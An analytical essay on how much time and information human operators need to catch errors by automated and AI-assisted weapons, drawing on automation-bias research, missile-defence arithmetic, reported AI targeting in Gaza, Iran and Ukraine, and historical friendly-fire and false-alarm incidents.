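People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by the experience of wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour, even though the task was simple and the signal was in plain view, and most software faults are harder to spot.

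Automation worsens the problem by giving people a reason to look elsewhere. Louw et al. describe drivers of automated cars turning their attention from the road to other activities, which may weaken their ability to perceive, comprehend and predict events. The operator of a reliable weapon has the same reason to look away. If the weapon makes a mistake on one target in ten thousand, she could watch diligently for months without seeing an error and conclude that watching is pointless.

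Even an alert operator may accept a wrong answer without checking it properly because it comes from a machine. This tendency is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), the American engineer and former naval pilot Mary Cummings argued that people tend to disregard contradictory information, or not look for it, once a computer has offered a solution they take to be correct, and that time pressure can make this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command, where decisions are urgent, conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

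ARI cites Cummings for the stronger claim that automation bias increases as engagement times get shorter. Her paper is mainly a review of aviation and military cases, so it makes this plausible but doesn't measure how much bias each lost second adds. In a later experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images. In 7 per cent of cases, the experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after wrong advice from an AI system. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

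For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators trust AI more without making them better at judging when it is wrong. The participants were members of the public, however, and soldiers who have used a particular weapon for years may behave differently.

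The most worrying result comes from two simulated drone-strike experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its mark and had to decide from memory whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their decision. The advice was random, but when it contradicted participants' decisions, they reversed them in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

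The task was deliberately hard, and the participants were students and online volunteers who had little at stake because no real drone was involved. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a trained crew would give in. It does show that a person can judge correctly, have a chance to keep that judgement, and still abandon it because of a machine that has no basis for its advice.

### Why the average is the wrong figure

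Suppose a military times 100 interventions by its operators. Eighty take 5 seconds, fifteen take 10 and five take 30, for an average of 7 seconds. If designers give the operators 7 seconds, 20 of the 100 interventions will come too late. With 10 seconds, 5 would still come too late, and only a 30-second allowance would cover all 100.

Liang and colleagues found that real takeover times typically have this lopsided shape, bunched at the short end with a long tail of slow responses, so a time limit based on the average is too short for slower people. In the meta-analysis, conditions with a longer average also had a much wider spread (the correlation was 0.82). Zhang and colleagues point out that the risk of a crash depends on outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and decline to derive a safe time limit from their averages.

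The studies' averages exclude some of the worst cases, because a driver who does not react before the collision has no takeover time. In the invented example, the average would still be 7 seconds if two more operators had never noticed the fault.

Operators' slowest reactions matter more when a fault appears in every copy of the software. Suppose ten operators each supervise a group of drones, and all the groups develop the same fault at once. If each operator independently has a 1 in 20 chance of needing 30 seconds to catch it, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will need that long.

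The averages also come from people with practice, since most of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Drivers were about 1 second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. A weapon's operator may face her first fault years after her training, and it may be of a kind that nobody has described to her. The operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to find the closed valve, so allowing a few extra seconds for slow reactions would not have been enough.

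### Time to think and time to look

More warning generally helps drivers. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve once drivers have more time than they need to take over, but get worse if the warning comes far too early. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or become less alert while they wait. The curve is qualitative, so it does not show how much warning is best.

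In most of these studies, people who had more time also had more information. A driver with 8 seconds sees more of the road than a driver with 2. The motorway experiment partly separates the two, because participants could take as long as they liked to place the cars after the clip ended. Those who had seen only 1 second of traffic still did worse than those who had watched for 12. Extra time to think did not make up for having seen less, although fading memories may account for part of the gap.

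The drone-strike experiments support the same conclusion. When the robot disagreed with participants, they could check its answer only against a faint memory of the images. Another 10 seconds might have steadied a few of them but would have given them no new evidence about the target. If they could have replayed the marked images, even a few seconds might have been enough to catch the robot's mistake.

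Extra time alone probably helps most when the operator already has the information but has not used it, for example when a second screen shows a friendly transponder signal she has not read. ARI treats time as necessary but insufficient, and adds that operators need training, displays that show the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect operators to question it. Each of these changes could also shorten the time needed.

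An experiment could directly test how much time a person needs to catch a machine's error. It would give trained operators either 5 or 20 seconds to check targeting recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong, and show the original sensor picture to only half of the operators in each group. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with military AI.

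## How much time combat leaves

An operator who needs 10 to 20 seconds to catch a weapon's mistake will have that long in some kinds of combat and not in others. A fast missile heading for a ship leaves the crew little time because they cannot see it until it is close. An officer approving a long list of targets can run short of time even if none of the targets is moving. A drone without a radio link may fly for twenty minutes, but nobody can call it back during that time.

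### Missiles that appear over the horizon

Many weapons that act faster than people can follow defend against something already in flight. They have to fire before it arrives, which limits how long they can wait for a person to respond. If the supposed missile is a friendly aircraft, the crew has to find that out within that time.

The following example is an illustration with round figures. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly near. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile is 5 metres above it, the missile comes into view at this distance:

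radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28

The factor of 4.12 converts heights in metres into a distance in kilometres and allows for the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 31 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. Suppose the radar and software need 5 seconds to track and label the object. The ship's interceptor averages 700 metres per second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres away so that the wreckage does not strike the ship. A cautious captain may also want to fire early enough to allow a second shot, after waiting 3 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed.

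| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 s | 31 s |
| Left for deciding, with one shot | 78 s | 21 s |
| Left for deciding, with time for a second shot | 69 s | 7 s |

An operator who needs 20 seconds to recognise a wrong label has nearly a minute to spare against the slower missile. Against the faster one she has 21 seconds, or only 7 if the captain wants time to fire again should the first interceptor miss. He could restore the other 14 seconds by firing two interceptors together at the last moment, but that would waste an interceptor whenever the first would have been enough. The shortage of time therefore depends partly on how much risk and expense the navy will accept.

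In practice, the crew could easily have less time. Radar echoes from the waves can hide a low missile, and the crew has 12 seconds instead of 21 if it first sees the fast missile at 20 kilometres. Several missiles arriving together would also divide the crew's attention.

A navy can also gain time by detecting missiles from further away. Doubling the height of the radar to 40 metres adds only about 8 seconds against the fast missile, but a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect it from about 235 kilometres, more than four minutes before impact.

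### Shorter and longer deadlines

Some armoured vehicles carry an active protection system, a small radar linked to launchers that destroy incoming rockets just before they hit. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds. Drivers in a simulator needed half a second just to look up after an alarm, so no crew could approve or veto the interception in time. The crew can decide only whether to switch the system on, and should first check whether its fragments could hit nearby friendly infantry.

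Bases under mortar fire have more time. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees that lands 5 kilometres away spends about 32 seconds in the air. Radar needs some of that time to plot the shell's path, and the gun can reach the shell only near the end of its flight. The C-RAM operators described earlier still manage to verify each target, partly because the software has already calculated where the gun must not fire. Soldiers on the base can also take cover when the alarm sounds, which reduces the harm from a shell that gets through while the operator hesitates.

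Bridges and fuel depots will usually still be there tomorrow. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres per hour covers only a kilometre in a minute, and a drone can follow it while somebody checks what it is. Delay matters more when a missile launcher is about to fire, or in the first hours of a war, when commanders want to hit many targets before the enemy can move or hide anything. But in most attacks on slow or fixed targets, a minute's delay does the attacker little harm, so a rule requiring delays could exempt missile defence and still cover a great deal of warfare.

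### How many machines one person can supervise

A person with plenty of time for one machine may have too little for ten. Researchers who study how people control robots call the number that one person can handle the *fan-out*. A simple formula estimates it:

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each interaction takes) + 1

Suppose a patrol drone can fly for 60 seconds before it needs its operator again, and each interaction takes her 10 seconds. After dealing with one drone, she has time for six others before the first needs her again, so she can manage seven. If the drones enter a busier area and need her after only 15 seconds, the formula gives 2.5, or two drones with a little time left over. The seven drones would then need at least three operators.

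Combat is likely to shorten the time between interactions, because the drones meet more objects that require a decision. It is also likely to lengthen each interaction, because the operator has to work out what is happening around a drone she has not looked at for a while. If each interaction takes 20 seconds and there are 15 seconds between them, she can safely manage only one drone.

The formula also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. If a fault in their shared software made all seven go wrong at once, she would take 60 seconds to reach the last one.

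Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified at a hearing of the US Congress's human rights commission that Military Times covered. She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, she said. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the lawmakers. Her testimony did not include measurements of how often supervisors fail.

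The same arithmetic applies to software that only recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, but it can produce recommendations faster than its users can check them:

average review time = (number of reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of targets

An army that doubles the number of targets without adding reviewers halves the time available to review each one. It can restore that time by employing more reviewers, but a ship's captain cannot gain time this way in the last 20 seconds of a missile's flight.

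### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's use of Lavender, an AI-assisted system, is the best-known example of hurried review. The system reportedly produced a database of some 37,000 potential human targets in Gaza (Moffett, 2026, *Faster, not wiser*). Israeli intelligence sources also said the rules for its use allowed significant civilian deaths in a strike on a single senior militant.

The most specific claim about timing comes from +972, an Israeli magazine that interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in 2024. Some of them said that early in the war they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, also writes that operators take "mere seconds", but she is arguing for binding limits on these systems and gives no further detail.

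The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders have no review logs to show how the military used the database or how carefully people checked the results.

If the officers' account is right, the number of names alone did not force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes per name, 20 analysts could review them in about 39 working days. Even if the list kept changing, 20 analysts is a modest staff for an army in a war that lasted many months.

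Analysts could check a man's identity days before an attack, but they could not know that early whether his neighbours would be in the building when the bomb hit. Because people move, part of the review has to happen shortly before the strike, however many analysts there are.

### A thousand targets a day in Iran

According to Hehir, American officials have confirmed that AI assisted with airstrikes in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, software that helps American forces merge intelligence and find targets, reportedly helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day. Moffett adds that the United States bombed more targets in the first 100 hours of the war than the coalition against the Islamic State had in over six months.

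Hehir gives a similar figure of 4,000 targets that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit in the first four days. The two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Hehir's figure counts claimed hits by both countries, and nobody has published the share that involved AI.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds around the clock. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, since many people can work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. Spending an hour on each target would require 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The Iranian campaign's very high tempo is therefore not evidence that people approved targets in seconds, because the number of reviewers and the time they took are not publicly known.

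Time pressure could grow. Hehir cites a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in one hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Spending a final hour checking each target would then take a thousand reviewers working at once, unless they had done most of the work in advance.

At the congressional hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, asked to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. To answer him, a military would need to record how long people spent checking each target, then compare how many targets were wrong among those checked quickly and those checked slowly.

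### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to Military Times, UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. Moffett puts it at more than 156. American military investigators said US forces had probably carried out the strike.

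The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall had appeared between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

AI's role in the strike is unproven. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not released its findings. According to Moffett, a US inquiry found that the school was still flagged as part of the base, and officials blamed outdated data rather than a fault in the technology.

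If that explanation is true, there was no technical malfunction, but software may still have brought the old record to a planner's attention, and the pace of the campaign may have kept people from checking it. The answer may never come out. Hehir recounts that when the Department of War was asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-assisted strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been involved.

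Whatever part AI played, nobody had to decide on this target within seconds. The wall had been standing for about a decade. Commanders may have wanted to hit many places at once on the first day, but their staff could have checked the target list weeks earlier. An analyst with a recent satellite image might have found the error in minutes, while one with only the outdated record might not have found it in an hour.

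Software might have helped. Feldstein told the commission that AI can detect changes in imagery and help verify intelligence, and it could flag a change such as a new wall around a building. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

### When nobody can reach the weapon

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. An enemy can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A drone that needs approval for each attack must then circle, fly home or land. Each of these preserves the person's veto but also lets anyone with a suitable jammer stop the attack. Jamming therefore favours drones that can carry on without the radio link, but without it their own side cannot call them back.

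Radio transmissions can also reveal an approaching drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, found that some Russian Molniya drones carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. Ukrainian detectors gave little warning of these drones, he said, according to *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

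Armies can make a drone resistant to jamming and still leave the choice of target to a person. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes a system in which a person picks the target and the drone completes the strike even if it then loses contact. The operator cannot correct a mistake once contact is lost, but has at least seen the particular object the drone will attack. Russian strike drones used to work in a similar way, but in a newer system the computer chooses the target, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* on the Ukrainian news site Цензор.НЕТ.

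Jamming of satellite navigation pushes designers in the same direction. Another Russian drone, the V2U, navigates by comparing images from its camera with stored pictures of the terrain. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence suspects Russia chose this method because Ukraine had disrupted satellite signals so effectively. Once a drone has a camera and a computer good enough to find its way, adding software that picks out targets is a fairly small step.

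Armies have other ways to counter jamming. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. Russian engineers have also fitted some Molniyas with Starlink satellite terminals, which resist jamming better and keep the pilot in control. But a basic Molniya is a single-use drone made of plywood and foam that costs about $300, so any extra equipment adds noticeably to its price.

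Losing contact with a weapon does not necessarily shorten the time before it does harm. At its top speed of 80 kilometres per hour, a Molniya takes about 11 minutes to fly 15 kilometres. If its operator realised a minute after launch that she had entered the wrong area, she would have about ten minutes left but could not correct the mistake without contact. People may also enter an area that looked empty at launch, since a person walking at an ordinary pace can cover more than 900 metres in 11 minutes.

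Control can fail without any enemy interference. Hehir mentions a US Navy test in which operators lost control of a drone for three minutes and it caused a tugboat to capsize. Alert operators should recognise a problem in far less time than that, but they can't correct it if the drone doesn't respond to their commands.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, about a test two years earlier. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front with an AI-controlled "Terminator mode" switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy said the drones hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

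People chose the area, and the drones then searched it for targets without a video feed or any other link to the operators. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The operators could not have foreseen or prevented a mistake. They inferred the deaths from a later flight by a piloted drone. That flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck but not what each quadcopter had recognised before it attacked, so nobody would have known if one of the soldiers had been trying to surrender.

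The evidence for the test is thin. It comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones, and the Ukrainian military did not answer questions about it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test.

Many reports called these the first killings of people by fully autonomous drones, though there may have been earlier ones in Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a data link had hunted retreating fighters there, but it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

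Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, according to an earlier article in Small Wars Journal (2026). Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told The Times of London that Ukraine spent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said that it attacked fuel stores and military equipment and that no civilians died. His account seems to conflict with the rules, unless they allow exceptions for tests or for attacks on equipment.

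### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniya drones in late June 2026, using interceptor drones (sUAS News, *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time*, 2026). On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale around the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia.

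On 6 July a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the city, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, Ukrainian officers and specialists who had examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software had then selected the exact target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the software's developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks.

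The evidence for autonomy is much stronger than in the Bakhmut test, though some of it is indirect. The drones had no antennas for remote control, but the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas might be following a programmed route. Better evidence comes from an unencrypted computer module that contained pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The New York Times reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, each with an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer inside. Accounts differ on whether investigators also recovered such a computer from the drone that killed the three people.

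Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, if the findings hold up. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise reports only that experts believe no human was in the loop.

The drone failed to get round a building, a mistake a human pilot can also make. It apparently did not mistake the three people for propane tanks. At 80 kilometres per hour, a drone covers its last 200 metres in 9 seconds, about as long as an alert supervisor might need to understand a problem. A pilot already steering by live video would need less time and might have pulled up on seeing the wall or the people running for shelter. But a Russian pilot might also have flown on, so the strike does not show that human control would have saved them.

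The attack would have been unsafe even if the software had worked perfectly, because igniting propane at a petrol station in a city could easily kill bystanders. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) observes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators selected a category of target rather than a victim, and that once a drone is out of contact, the only human decisions that can matter are those made before launch. The operators could have taken as long as they liked over those decisions, since the petrol station was at a fixed location.

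## What operators did with seconds and with minutes

Nobody could overrule the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but air-defence crews and officers watching for nuclear attack have been able to overrule their systems. Official inquiries into several accidents and false alarms describe how long they had and what they did. Few of these systems were autonomous weapons, though the crews and officers all had to decide whether to believe what a machine was showing them.

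### A Tornado over Kuwait

In March 2003, in the first days of the American-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the sequence of events. Shortly before three in the morning, as the aircraft began to descend towards its base, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. When they received no answer, they launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen.

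ARI claims that the operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact. It cites *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system for over 35 years, but Hawley gives no such figure. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. ARI's number is also physically implausible, because an interceptor needs several seconds just to climb to the Tornado's altitude of nearly 18,000 feet.

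ARI uses the ten seconds to support its proposal for a minimum delay of five seconds before an autonomous attack. Commanders could waive the delay, and it would not apply to time-critical defensive systems. The crew that attacked the Tornado had about a minute, which is twelve times the proposed minimum and several times the 10 to 20 seconds that an alert operator might need to correct an error she already suspects. But the crew did not suspect an error and had few ways to discover one.

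The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The IFF check was also weaker than it looked. The Tornado's transponder could not answer the encrypted query because of a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

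A crew would expect no reply from a missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply was therefore poor evidence of an enemy, but the crew had little other evidence to use.

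The computer worked as programmed but misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its programmers had written broad criteria to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

It also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, without the crew having to work out what was wrong. But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising threats in general more than false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

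### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left Patriot units in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley says that commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch. Less than two weeks after the Tornado's loss, under this arrangement, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

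In Hawley's account, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant his batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

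The director either did not know that his order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. The standby rule improved the crew's chance of correcting the machine but made it harder to predict, because a routine order to prepare now triggered a launch.

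The official summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled its track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that the missile was heading for it. Each site's report made the others more confident that it was a missile, and the centre ordered two launches.

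The accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire and whether the missile on the screen was a mislabelled aircraft or nothing. Hawley's version deserves weight because he led the Army's later work on operator vigilance and his team read documents from the inquiries. However, he published it 14 years after the event. The official summary does not explain how the operators confused a fighter with a much faster missile. In both versions, the crews treated agreement between Patriot units as confirmation. Both units had the same type of radar and software, so the second report should have added much less confidence than it did.

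An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he could have aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. By December 2004, US Central Command had said it planned no disciplinary action. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, had meanwhile barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence.

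### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

Patriot did very well against the targets its crews were expecting. The Defense Science Board counts nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriots engaged all nine, and none caused damage or casualties. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

American Patriots made only 11 engagements in the war, and two were fatal errors against friendly aircraft, so when a battery fired, it was firing at a friend 18 per cent of the time. An operator looking at a hostile symbol needs to know that figure. The same two errors amount to about one in 20,000 friendly flights, a rate that makes it easy to trust the system too much. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate machine will produce a worrying share of false alarms.

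The Army had reason to expect Patriot to target friendly planes. CBS News reported that it had kept doing so on the test range, and that a 1996 Pentagon report described "very high" levels of such errors in the early 1990s. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that later software upgrades had not fully fixed the misclassifications seen in tests, and that operators' training did not cover them. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also made its users more confident and narrowed their attention to ballistic missiles. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that 12 years of concentrating on those missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air.

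Part of the problem was the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would be that high, so an operator could reasonably let the computer take over. Lower down, among airliners and returning bombers, operators had to handle ambiguous cases, but automatic mode gave them few chances to step in.

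### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The tapes showed that Aegis had correctly tracked an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code. The crew had believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

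The mistake began when an operator picked up a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left nearly half an hour late. The crew radioed warnings, mostly on a military channel that airliners do not monitor, and no one replied. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending and picking up speed. The tapes show that it was still climbing when the captain, Will Rogers, gave permission to fire.

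Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to attack it. He waited for part of that time, letting the aircraft come well inside the 20 nautical miles at which he had planned to shoot. Waiting did not help because the reports reaching him kept getting worse. Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role, as people who expected an attack made what they saw fit that expectation. The large displays in front of Rogers did not show altitude, so others had to read it to him from smaller screens.

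The frigate USS Sides was nearby, tracking the same aircraft. Her captain, David Carlson, concluded that it was not a threat, partly because his ship had detected no fighter radar from it and he did not think an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. He had about as much time to decide as Rogers. But he was not in the gun battle, and nobody was telling him that the aircraft was diving at his ship, so it does not follow that he was simply the better judge.

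### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

A similar disaster happened outside Tehran on 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack. A Revolutionary Guard unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in March 2021, the crew had moved their Russian-made Tor missile system and then failed to realign it with north. Its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be coming from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He was under orders not to fire without permission, but he fired anyway,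 roughly 45 seconds after he detected the aircraft, and again about 30 seconds later.

Three days after the attack, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Guard's aerospace commander, gave the first official explanation, saying that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. As with the Tornado, the commonly repeated figure of ten seconds is several times shorter than the interval in the later inquiry. A very short deadline makes an accident look unavoidable, which can suit both a military that wants to excuse its operator and a critic who wants to slow weapons down.

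Forty-five seconds gave the operator little time to repair the broken link, but his orders already covered what to do without one. Several other airliners had taken off from the same airport that morning, and a correctly aligned radar or a working link to the command centre would probably have shown that this was another. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but faulted Iran for not properly explaining why the crew had made so many mistakes. Nearly all the detail about the missile unit comes from the Iranian government, whose forces fired, so the timeline is less certain than the one for the Vincennes.

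### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. It was realistic because exercise data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers.

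Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, and none had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about six minutes, during which fighters took off and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. The computers had correctly displayed data that people had entered by mistake, and other people caught the error.

A machine fault caused the false alarm the following June. Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. When staff called NORAD, its officers said they had no sign of an attack. The warning disappeared, then returned as a wave of land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed something different again. The attack was hard to believe because it kept changing and looked different in each building, and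 the sensors had still detected nothing.

The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that passed messages from NORAD to the other commands. To check that the lines were working, the equipment continually sent messages reporting zero missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The most famous false alarm came on the Soviet side. *Army of None* recounts that it happened at a dangerous time, just over three weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, a new satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

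He told them that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had taken about five minutes and was far from certain. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Colleagues examining the satellites' visual pictures saw no missiles, though the light was so bad that they might have missed real ones.

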